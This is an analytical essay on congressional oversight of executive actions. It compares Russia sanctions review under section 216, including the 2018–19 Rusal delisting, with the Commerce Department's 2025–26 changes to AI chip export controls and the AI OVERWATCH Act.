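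The president must give reasons and state whether the step is intended to significantly change US policy towards Russia. That statement determines which committees review the step. If the president says it is intended to do so, the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees review it. Otherwise, the Senate Banking and House Financial Services committees do.

The president must then wait 30 calendar days, or 60 in summer, unless Congress passes a law approving the step before then. If both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, the president must wait another 12 days from its passage. A veto adds a further 10 days, which gives Congress time to try to override it. The Mast amendment to the defence bill has no such extensions.

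Suppose Commerce notified Congress of a licence for H200s on 10 March, and both chambers passed a resolution against it on 5 April. Under the Mast amendment, the resolution would have to become law before 9 April to block the licence. The president could leave it unsigned until then, and Commerce could then issue the licence. If section 216's extensions applied, Commerce would have to wait until 18 April, or until 26 April if the president vetoed the resolution on 15 April.

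Section 216 fast-tracks only part of the process. In each chamber, only the majority or minority leader can introduce a resolution, although Senate leaders can name someone else. A committee that has not reported the resolution after ten days loses control of it. Senators then vote, without debate, on whether to take it up. This prevents the majority leader from keeping the resolution off the floor, but the text in the U.S. Code sets no limit on debate once the Senate has taken it up. Opponents can therefore filibuster the resolution, which they cannot do to a resolution against an arms sale.

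### The Rusal case

On 6 April 2018 the Treasury Department imposed sanctions on Oleg Deripaska, a Russian billionaire with close ties to President Vladimir Putin, and on companies he owned or controlled. The companies included Rusal, the world's second-largest aluminium producer; its parent company, En+; and EuroSibEnergo, a power company. Rusal lost half its market value, according to FPRI (2019), a foreign policy think tank, and aluminium prices soared. The Treasury set a deadline for businesses to end their dealings with the sanctioned companies, then repeatedly extended it while negotiating with those companies.

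On 19 December the Treasury notified Congress that it planned to lift the sanctions on the three companies, but not on Deripaska. The review ran until 17 January 2019. During those 30 days, Congress broke for Christmas, much of the government shut down over a budget dispute, and Democrats took control of the House. Eliot Engel, the new chairman of House Foreign Affairs, complained that committees had not had time to organise (*Disapproval of President's Proposal Relating to Application of Certain Sanctions*, Congressional Record, 2019). The summer extension did not apply to the Christmas holidays or the start of a new Congress, and the AI OVERWATCH texts have the same gap.

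Committee chairs asked the Treasury to postpone its decision. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin briefed House members, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the briefing "a waste of time", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Treasury's Mnuchin defends U.S. decision to lift sanctions on Russian firms*. Congress was also under pressure from another deadline, 21 January, when the temporary licences that let businesses keep dealing with the companies were due to expire. If Congress blocked the plan and the Treasury did not renew the licences, members risked being blamed for the damage, as JD Supra's *OFAC begins process to delist oligarch* (2018) noted.

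Chuck Schumer, the Democratic minority leader, used section 216 to force a vote on the resolution in the Republican-controlled Senate. On 15 January the majority leader, Mitch McConnell, moved to set it aside and lost by 42 to 57. The Senate then agreed by 57 to 42 to take it up, according to Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, January 15, 2019* (2019). The next day a motion to end debate also got 57 votes, including those of eleven Republicans, but it needed 60.

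On 17 January the House passed its own resolution by 362 to 53, with 136 Republicans in favour. Schumer asked the Senate to vote on the House resolution before the review expired at midnight. McConnell objected, according to the Congressional Record, and the review ended without another vote. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 27 January.

Under the arms-sale procedure, 57 votes would have been more than enough to pass the resolution. Trump would then have had to veto a measure that most House Republicans supported. The House had far more than the two-thirds it needed to override him, but the Senate would have needed 67 votes, ten more than the resolution received. Because of the filibuster, Trump avoided an embarrassing veto, but his decision would probably have stood without it.

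### Did the prospect of review improve the terms?

The Treasury obtained substantial changes at the companies before it notified Congress. The table lists the main ones, taken from the Treasury Department's (2018) letter to congressional leaders.

| | Before the sanctions | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Deripaska's stake in En+ | About 70 percent | 44.95 percent |
| Independent directors of En+ | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
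| Independent directors of Rusal | 6 of 18 | 8 of 14 |

Deripaska could vote no more than 35 percent of En+'s shares. He would receive no cash for the shares he gave up, and any future dividends would go into a frozen account. The companies had to certify every month that they were complying, and the Treasury could reimpose the sanctions if they broke the terms.

Parts of the Treasury's approach look like a response to Congress. On 5 December Robert Menendez, the senior Democrat on Senate Foreign Relations, warned of "strong opposition in Congress" unless the companies cut their ties with Deripaska and his family, according to CNN (2018). Under the agreement, an independent third party would vote the shares of investors with family or professional ties to Deripaska. On the day the Treasury notified Congress, it also announced new sanctions on other Russian targets, including military intelligence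 officers. Taylor called this "a classic move designed to blunt criticism".

But the agreement's central term came from ordinary sanctions policy. The Treasury automatically blocks any company in which a sanctioned person owns 50 percent or more, and Mnuchin had said publicly, well before the notice, that Rusal could escape sanctions if Deripaska's holding fell below that level. Menendez's letter also came too late to influence most of the agreement, because the negotiations lasted eight months and he sent it two weeks before they ended. However, the companies and the Treasury had known about section 216 from the start and may have negotiated with it in mind.

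Earlier in 2018, another sanctioned Russian billionaire, Viktor Vekselberg, had reduced his stake in the Swiss engineering company Sulzer as part of a settlement. In the Atlantic Council's *The RUSAL deal*, the former Treasury sanctions adviser Brian O'Toole judged the two deals very similar, except that Rusal's owners accepted much stricter reporting and auditing. Congress may have been the reason, but Rusal was also a much larger company, and its main shareholder would still hold almost 45 percent of its parent, so the Treasury had good reason to demand closer monitoring anyway.

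The agreement did not satisfy its critics. Menendez told the Senate that a stake of 44.95 percent was still too high. O'Toole, however, thought the terms appeared to meet the senator's own goals. Jim Himes, a House Democrat, said that people and companies connected to Deripaska would own another 28 percent of the shares. The Treasury replied that independent people would vote those shares, but Himes said he had asked three times who they were and received no answer.

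The clearest effect of section 216 was to make the Treasury explain itself in public. The Treasury sent Congress a detailed letter on the companies' ownership, boards and monitoring. Members found weaknesses in the plan before it took effect, but they did not get the Treasury to change it during the 30 days. If Commerce had to certify chip sales, Congress might likewise learn a lot about a buyer without being able to alter the licence.

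### Why Congress reviews only the lifting of sanctions

The Treasury did not have to warn Congress before it imposed sanctions on Deripaska in April 2018. It acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president restrict trade and freeze property after declaring a national emergency. The president is supposed to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", but the act sets no waiting period. The president must report to Congress immediately after using the power and then every six months.

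There is a practical reason to give notice before lifting sanctions but not before imposing them. If the Treasury had announced the sanctions on Deripaska 30 days early, he could have moved money out of reach of US banks or transferred shares to relatives. Giving notice before lifting them carried no such risk, because they remained in force while Congress considered the plan.

Advance notice of chip rules helps buyers stockpile only if it covers new restrictions. Congress can require Commerce to wait before it permits sales, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would, and still let it stop them at once. ECRA's general duty of advance notice does cover new restrictions, so a stricter version could make stockpiling easier unless Congress exempted those restrictions.

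Reviewing only relief can make sanctions less useful as a bargaining tool. O'Toole argued that Congress should leave decisions on lifting them to the Treasury. In the Congressional Record's *Disapproving the President's Proposal to Take an Action* (2019), Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that sanctioned companies needed a way off the list if they changed their behaviour, and that without one they would turn to the courts or to evasion. If Congress had rejected the Rusal agreement, the next company might have seen little point in reforming.

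This objection is weaker for chips. The main purpose of the controls is to limit China's computing power, and a Chinese company cannot become exempt from them by appointing independent directors. The objection would matter more if a president wanted to trade chip sales for concessions from China.

### Relief that avoids the wait

The Treasury used licences to give Deripaska's companies considerable relief without a review. It kept Rusal's customers supplied for eight months by extending temporary licences. It also extended licences for GAZ Group, a vehicle maker linked to Deripaska that was not part of the December notice. On 20 December 2018, one day after notifying Congress about the other companies, it extended GAZ's relief until March 2019.

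Section 216 exempts routine licences that do not significantly alter policy towards Russia, and the executive decides first whether a licence qualifies. Each extension of a licence may look routine, but a series of them can let a company continue trading for months. The AI OVERWATCH Act has no exemption for routine licences.

Section 216 also covers fewer of the current Russia sanctions than its title suggests. The executive orders it covers date from 2014 to 2016. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Biden administration based most of its new sanctions on an order from 2021. As section 216 is worded, a president could lift many of these newer sanctions without reporting to Congress or waiting. In April 2026 senators introduced a bill to expand congressional review of actions on Russia sanctions. It went to the Foreign Relations Committee, according to The Lobby News'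 *A bill to amend the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act* (2026).

An administration can also put less effort into enforcement. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded KleptoCapture, a task force it created in 2022 to enforce sanctions on Russian oligarchs. Disbanding it did not end or waive any sanctions, so it did not trigger section 216.

Congress had no equivalent of section 216 for Syria. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, Trump announced in May 2025 that he would lift US sanctions on the country. Within days the Treasury issued a general licence, which allows a whole class of transactions, and the State Department suspended the main sanctions law for 180 days. At the end of June Trump revoked the executive orders behind the Syria sanctions. Congress repealed the sanctions law in December, nearly seven months after the relief began. Congress supported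 the president's policy, but companies were already relying on the new rules by the time it voted.

The Iran review act would make that approach harder if the United States reached a new nuclear agreement with Iran. The act was still in the U.S. Code in February 2026. It defines an agreement broadly enough to include political commitments that are not legally binding, so a president could not avoid the review just by declining to call the deal a treaty.

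In September 2026 Trump signed a bipartisan sanctions law meant to put pressure on Russia over the war in Ukraine. Late on Friday 16 October, days before the sanctions were due to start, he issued an executive order waiving nearly all of the law's substantive sanctions, tariffs and restrictions, according to Raufoglu in *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Waives Most Russia Sanctions Passed by Congress* (2026), linked the decision to Trump's efforts to end the war and to hold down energy prices before the midterm elections.

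The text of section 216 does not seem to cover this waiver. It lists sanctions under earlier laws, and its rule on waivers concerns sanctions that the president has already imposed on a particular person. Members of both parties condemned the order, but PBS News' *Trump's decision to waive Russian sanctions outrages Congress* (2026) reported that Congress had no quick way to counter it. To restore the sanctions against Trump's wishes, Congress would have to pass another law and override his veto.

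If Congress banned chip sales instead of requiring notice of them, but included a broad power to waive the ban, a president could undo it as easily as Trump waived the Russia sanctions. Congress could keep such a power for emergencies but require a waiting period before each waiver takes effect.

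## Can Commerce change chip policy without giving notice?

Commerce can change chip policy without giving notice in most cases. ECRA required advance notice of three of the eight major decisions on chip exports in 2025 and 2026, all of them published rules. The administration made the other five by letter, press release, presidential statement, private assurance or individual licence. There is no public record that Commerce notified the congressional committees in advance of any of the eight, although it may have done so in confidence.

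In November 2026, a House committee released licence records that BIS had compiled six months earlier, giving Congress its fullest public account of who was buying H200s. The Senate's defence package already included new chip limits. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive probably did more than the records to get those limits into the final bill.

### The main decisions

| Decision | Date | Instrument | Did ECRA require advance notice? | What Congress was told |
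|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop H20 sales to China | April 2025 | "Is informed" letter to Nvidia | No | No notice is public; Nvidia disclosed the requirement on 15 April |
| Stop enforcing the AI diffusion rule | 13 May 2025 | Press release | No, but the Congressional Review Act required a submission | GAO found a year later that the Act applied |
| Allow H20 sales again | July 2025 | Assurance to Nvidia, then licences | No | Five senators complained that the administration had not consulted Congress |
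| Suspend the affiliates rule for a year | 12 November 2025 | Published rule | Yes | No advance notice is public; BIS submitted the finished rule |
| Allow H200 sales to China | 8 December 2025 | Statement by President Trump | No | No notice is public before the announcement |
| Review H200 applications case by case | 15 January 2026 | Published rule | Yes | No notice is public before BIS released the text on 13 January |
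| License about 880,000 chips for China | By 11 May 2026 | Individual licences | No | A House committee published the records on 19 November |
| Restrict remote access to chips | 19 November 2026 | Published rule | Yes | No notice is public before BIS released the text on 16 November |

Notice under section 4821 goes to two committees, and neither they nor Commerce have to publish it, so the lack of a public record does not prove that Commerce broke the law. The January 2026 rule cites section 4821 twice to explain why BIS could skip public comment, but it does not mention the duty in that section to notify Congress.

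The two H20 decisions had large effects without any change to the EAR. BIS told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and in July the administration assured the company that it would grant licences. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025), five senators, including Warren and Schumer, wrote to complain that the administration had not consulted Congress and was treating export controls like "concessions in a trade negotiation". Warren was the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, but the administration owed the committee no notice because it had not amended the EAR.

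The affiliates rule did amend the EAR. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to any business they owned at least 50 percent of, so a listed company could no longer avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, Colleagues Commend Trump Administration's Closure of BIS Loophole* (2025), Mast praised the rule for closing loopholes. Six weeks after issuing the rule, BIS suspended it until 9 November 2026 as part of a deal Trump had reached with Xi in Busan, South Korea.

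On 5 March 2026, Warren introduced a resolution to overturn the suspension, and it reached the Senate calendar on 30 April (U.S. Senate, *S.J. Res. 112*, 2026). By then, nearly half of the one-year suspension had passed, and the resolution still needed votes in both chambers and Trump's signature. A 12-month BIS concession may therefore expire before Congress decides whether to overturn it.

BIS can also change policy by doing nothing. Legis1 reported that BIS added no companies to the Entity List for eight months, which critics in both parties linked to the talks with Beijing. BIS doesn't have to give notice when it declines to add companies, even if this protects dozens of Chinese buyers from new restrictions.

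Commerce used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make the AI developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare. The models were back on 1 July, 19 days later, so a 30-day waiting period would have lasted longer than the episode.

### A rule dropped by press release

The AI diffusion rule required companies to comply with most of it by 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. In November 2025, Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. GAO answered in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated 12 May.

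GAO treated Commerce's planned repeal of the diffusion rule separately from its instruction not to enforce the rule, although Commerce had announced them together. The repeal was not ready for review because Commerce had not yet taken the steps needed to carry it out. But the instruction was final and applied to every exporter. GAO concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and that the Act required Commerce to submit it to Congress before it took effect.

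Commerce had mainly objected that the press release was only the first step towards a new regulation, and had cited a court's test for when an agency's action is final. GAO replied that this test determines when someone can sue an agency, not when Congress can review what the agency has done.

Commerce also argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. It compared the press release to a Justice Department memo that adopted a "zero-tolerance" policy on illegal entry, which GAO had found in 2018 was exempt from the Act. GAO distinguished the two because the memo changed how often prosecutors brought cases but did not change anyone's legal duties, whereas Commerce had in practice removed the duty to get a licence. Commerce had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", so the decision was hard to describe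 as an internal matter.

Commerce's argument about discretion has some merit. No agency can pursue every violation, and Congress would be overwhelmed if it had to review every change in priorities. But announcing that an entire regulation will have no effect differs in practice from pursuing fewer cases. If such an announcement doesn't have to be submitted to Congress, an administration can avoid the Congressional Review Act whenever it wants to loosen controls.

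GAO's decision did not make Commerce enforce the diffusion rule, because GAO gives Congress legal opinions and cannot order an agency to act on them. The decision appeared in the Senate's record on 18 May, according to Congress.wiki (2026). The Senate usually treats publication in its record as the start of the period for a fast-track resolution, which the president could veto.

The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in force. On that reading, Nvidia still needed a licence or an exception to sell H200s to a customer in Poland, even though BIS had promised not to punish it for selling without one.

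In July 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee, Warren used her right of access under ECRA to demand documents from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who leads BIS. Her letter concerned what she called the "foundry loophole", a side effect of the same decision. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. Huawei had used an intermediary to order potentially millions of advanced chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. In January 2025 BIS responded with a rule that made foundries presume that any advanced chip they exported needed a licence, unless they had carried out certain checks.

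That presumption matters only if the chip would need a licence for its destination. Suppose an unknown company in Malaysia orders AI chips from TSMC. The diffusion rule applied worldwide, so TSMC would need a licence to ship them. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, TSMC could presume the chips were advanced and still ship them without risking a penalty. The Malaysian company could then pass them to Huawei.

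Warren sent her letter 14 months after the press release. If Commerce had explained its decision to the committees first, someone might have noticed the gap between the two rules, though the connection is technical and BIS itself seems to have missed it. Notice can help catch such gaps even when Congress has no chance of blocking a decision.

### The January 2026 rule on the H200

BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second that are exported from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. Case-by-case review removes the presumption that BIS will refuse an application unless the exporter shows why its sale is an exception.

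Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both meet these limits. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, is well within both. AMD advertises about 2,615 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the MI325X, without sparsity, which gives a TPP of about 20,900. Its memory bandwidth is about 6,000 GB/s. A slightly lower TPP limit would have excluded the MI325X but not the H200.

An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to meet nine requirements:

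1. It states how many of the chips it has shipped to US customers, and gives their specifications.
2. It certifies that the sale will not delay any US order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity needed for US customers.
3. It shows that exports to China and Macau will stay within a cap based on US sales.
4. It confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and that certain barred parties will not get remote access.
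5. It describes how the buyer screens its own customers.
6. It lists the expected remote users that are in China, Russia or six other places, or have a parent company there.
7. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter verifies that the buyer will not give trained models to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
8. It describes the physical security at the buyer's site.
9. It confirms that an independent US laboratory will check every shipment before export.

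The laboratory can test a sample from each batch. It must be based in the United States and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. Its part of the rule is the easiest to verify, because it can measure a chip's speed before the chip leaves the country. Much of the rest depends on what Chinese buyers tell Nvidia about their customers and plans.

Under BIS's January rule, an exporter can get case-by-case review by promising to submit the certification before it ships the chips. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, Commerce itself would make the certifications and send them to Congress before approving the licence. This matters for accountability, because under the January rule Commerce can say that it relied on the exporter's word.

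The cap is looser than it sounds. The rule's introduction says that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The regulation itself measures this in total computing power, from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States until the date of the application. For a single model, each chip has the same TPP, so the two versions give the same answer. Suppose US customers have received 1.6 million H200s:

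Cap = 0.5 × (1,600,000 × 15,832) ÷ 15,832 = 800,000 chips

The calculation includes US sales from previous years. If 1.5 million H200s went to American customers before 2026 and only 100,000 in 2026, Nvidia could still send China 800,000 in 2026, eight times as many as the United States would receive that year. This could easily happen with an ageing chip, since American companies move on to newer products that China cannot buy.

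On the other hand, the cap discourages chips made specially for China. A chip that Nvidia had never sold in the United States would have a cap of zero, because the cap is half of the US total.

Chinese-owned companies outside China still face a presumption of denial under the rule. Alibaba would therefore have a better chance of getting approval for H200s at a data centre in Shanghai than at one in Malaysia. This keeps the sales routed through the United States.

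That channel also helps the government collect the 25 percent that Trump announced in December 2025. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing. The administration imposed a 25 percent import duty on 14 January, alongside BIS's rule, as Covington noted. Section 4821 did not cover the duty because it did not amend the EAR.

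Kessler said sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology, according to BIS. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee mostly accepted the plan at a hearing soon after the rule came out, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Mast worried about China's access to the chips but answered Democratic critics by citing the rule's conditions, including its ban on military users. Bill Huizenga, another Republican, warned that rules "are only as good as your willingness to enforce them".

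### What the licence records showed

Members could not tell from the rule how BIS would apply it. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish records of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Companies had asked to sell about 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26 percent. The committee called the records the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history.

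The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies. Their 272,000 chips make up 31 percent of the total. McGuire said this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review".

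The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, which bars "military end users" as the EAR define them. A company can be on the Pentagon's list without meeting that definition. Some of the buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But a member of Congress who heard in January that no military user would get chips could reasonably have expected a different result.

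Mast also said that Nvidia's applications named two suspected "smuggling fronts", Maginfra and New Matrix. He said it would be a serious concern "if" BIS had approved sales to them, but did not say that it had. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low". If the committee had received the files in advance, it could have asked why and sent someone to look at the two companies' offices, which the New York Times later reported were empty.

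The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon thought the records showed that the system was working, since BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips requested. That rate is good evidence that Commerce didn't approve everything, but weaker evidence of careful review, because companies often ask for more than they need when they expect rationing. The approved total was also close to the 900,000 H200s that Khawam thought the cap would allow. This may be a coincidence, particularly as the total includes AMD's chips, but the cap may have limited sales more than scrutiny of the buyers did. A BIS spokesperson said that several agencies took part in the decisions and that Congress had also received information on refusals.

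The records came from a BIS summary dated 11 May that covered 21 approved applications, averaging almost 42,000 chips each, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Twenty-one approvals in about six months is less than one a week, which helps to answer the objection that Congress could not cope with a notice for every licence. BIS had predicted that the January rule would lead to 100 extra applications a year, or about two a week. Two committees could read that many, though the number would grow if the Act also covered small orders of weaker chips.

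The summary described the chips as "approved, not shipped". If the committees had received the files before BIS approved the licences, they could have raised questions about Tencent or the suspected fronts before any chip left the United States. By the time of the public disclosure, 192 days after the summary, Chinese companies had received some of the chips.

Deliveries were still far below the approved amount. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been "very few" deliveries, and Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. According to Inquisitr, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200s and related chips in China. At about $27,000 per chip, the average price implied by Chinese orders in January, that revenue would represent roughly 89,000 chips, or a tenth of the number approved.

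For most of 2026, the Chinese government probably did more to limit these sales than Commerce or Congress. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, attributed the low sales to Beijing's failure to authorise imports. Congress does not appear to have caused the shortfall. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but did not publicly link the decision to pressure from Congress.

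### Did the disclosure move the bills?

The records came out in the middle of a scandal about Nvidia, so it is easy to give them too much credit for what happened next. The order of events was:

- September 2026: Senate Republicans had already agreed to put the chip bills into a package of changes to the defence bill. The defence bill itself was stuck until after the November elections, Roll Call reported.
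- 8 to 12 November: Jensen Huang admitted to an affair and resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Reports identified the woman as an executive at Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer in Singapore, and said US officials believed that she had spied for China.
- 12 November: House and Senate committee chairmen sent letters asking Huang, Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to appear.
- 16 November: BIS released its rule on remote access.
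- 19 November: The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records.
- 1 December: House investigators questioned Huang, whom Nvidia had by then rehired as chief executive, for about 12 hours.
- 3 December: Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Its chairman, Tim Scott, had approved the inclusion of the chip bills shortly before the hearing.
- 8 December: The final text of the defence bill came out with the AI OVERWATCH Act in it.

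The bills had been in the Senate package since the summer, so the disclosure cannot explain why they were there. It did not start the investigations either. A week before the records came out, the Republican and Democratic leaders in the Senate were both calling for an inquiry into Huang (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, described Huang as a leading opponent of export controls and said the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion".

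The congressional hearings also focused on chip smuggling. After the House interview, a Republican chairman accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of "willful blindness" about smuggling and said Huang had "recanted" his earlier position, according to *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026). Huang had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. At the Senate hearing, members asked him about chips smuggled into China, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and his relationship with Megaspeed's former executive, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

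Smuggling is a better reason for tracking chips and strengthening enforcement than for requiring advance notice of licences, because smugglers do not apply for a licence to send chips to China. Notice could catch a front company only if an exporter named it in an application, as Mast says Nvidia did. Warren came closer to the issue of oversight when she asked at the hearing "why our government let him do that".

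In 2025, lobbying by Nvidia and the White House kept the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. The industry lobbied against chip limits again in 2026, but after the scandal members were much less willing to be seen helping Nvidia. The Business Times reported that criticism of Huang in both parties had "propelled lawmakers to back the package". The bills had broad support before the scandal, and Nvidia's loss of influence probably removed the main obstacle to including them.

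The licence records may still have contributed, because they gave members specific numbers and buyers to cite two weeks before Scott approved the bills. Scott has not publicly explained how much they mattered to him, and too much else happened in those four weeks to isolate their effect. Advance notice played no visible part. The information came from ECRA's right of access after the fact, and a majority of the committee had to vote to publish it.

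It is also hard to credit the disclosure with changing Commerce's policy. BIS released the remote-access rule four days after Huang resigned and three days before the committee published the records. BIS said the Treasury Department and the White House National Security Council had directed and written it. Officials may have been preparing the rule for months, or the White House may have hurried it out because of the scandal.

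If other parts of the government write BIS's rules, notice from Commerce becomes less useful. The two committees that oversee BIS would be dealing with an agency that had not made the decision and might not be able to change it. Senate Banking also oversees parts of the Treasury, but neither committee controls the National Security Council, whose staff rarely testify to Congress.

### Did buyers stockpile before new restrictions?

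Chinese companies have bought more chips than they immediately needed when they expected tighter controls. Tencent told investors in November 2023, a month after BIS rewrote its chip thresholds, that it had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China and could keep developing its main AI model for at least two more generations. It gave a similar assurance in May 2025, after the H20 restriction. These statements do not show how much of the stockpile Tencent bought because it expected a particular rule.

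Nvidia's accounts are better evidence for early 2025. In late January, the press reported that US officials were considering limits on the H20. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s between then and 9 April, when BIS told the company it needed a licence. The requirement blocked another $2.5 billion of shipments before the quarter ended on 27 April. Nvidia's total revenue from China that quarter was about $5.5 billion, the same as in the previous quarter. With the blocked shipments, it would have been about $8 billion, roughly 45 percent more.

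Buyers may have been rushing to get chips before a ban. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a successful AI model in January, which made other Chinese companies want more computing power regardless of a ban. Both probably contributed, and Nvidia's figures do not separate them.

The same figures give a rough idea of what a waiting period could have cost. Nvidia was due to ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the 18 days after the letter. If BIS had needed to wait 30 days before the requirement took effect, and shipments had continued at that rate, Nvidia could have sent China about $4.2 billion more:

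$2.5 billion × 30 ÷ 18 ≈ $4.2 billion

The estimate assumes that buyers would not have sped up their orders, though they probably would have if they had learned of the notice. It also assumes that Nvidia had enough chips ready. Nvidia probably had a large supply, because it took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, mostly for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The estimate supports letting BIS impose restrictions at once, even if Congress makes it wait before permitting sales.

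Orders for the H200 are harder to interpret. By 13 January 2026, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million, worth over $54 billion, and Nvidia had to restart production, according to Reuters' *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions* (2026). The United States was loosening its controls at the time, but some companies may have wanted to buy before it reversed its policy again, as it had done twice with the H20. However, Chinese companies had been unable to buy the H200 legally for years, so heavy demand would not be surprising in any case.

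Nvidia's H200 sales in China also rose, from less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter to $2.4 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026. Congress was then considering bills that would cancel existing licences, which gave buyers a reason to hurry. However, BIS had granted the licences only in May, and Nvidia would have needed time to test and ship the chips, so sales might have risen in that quarter even if nobody had expected a new law.
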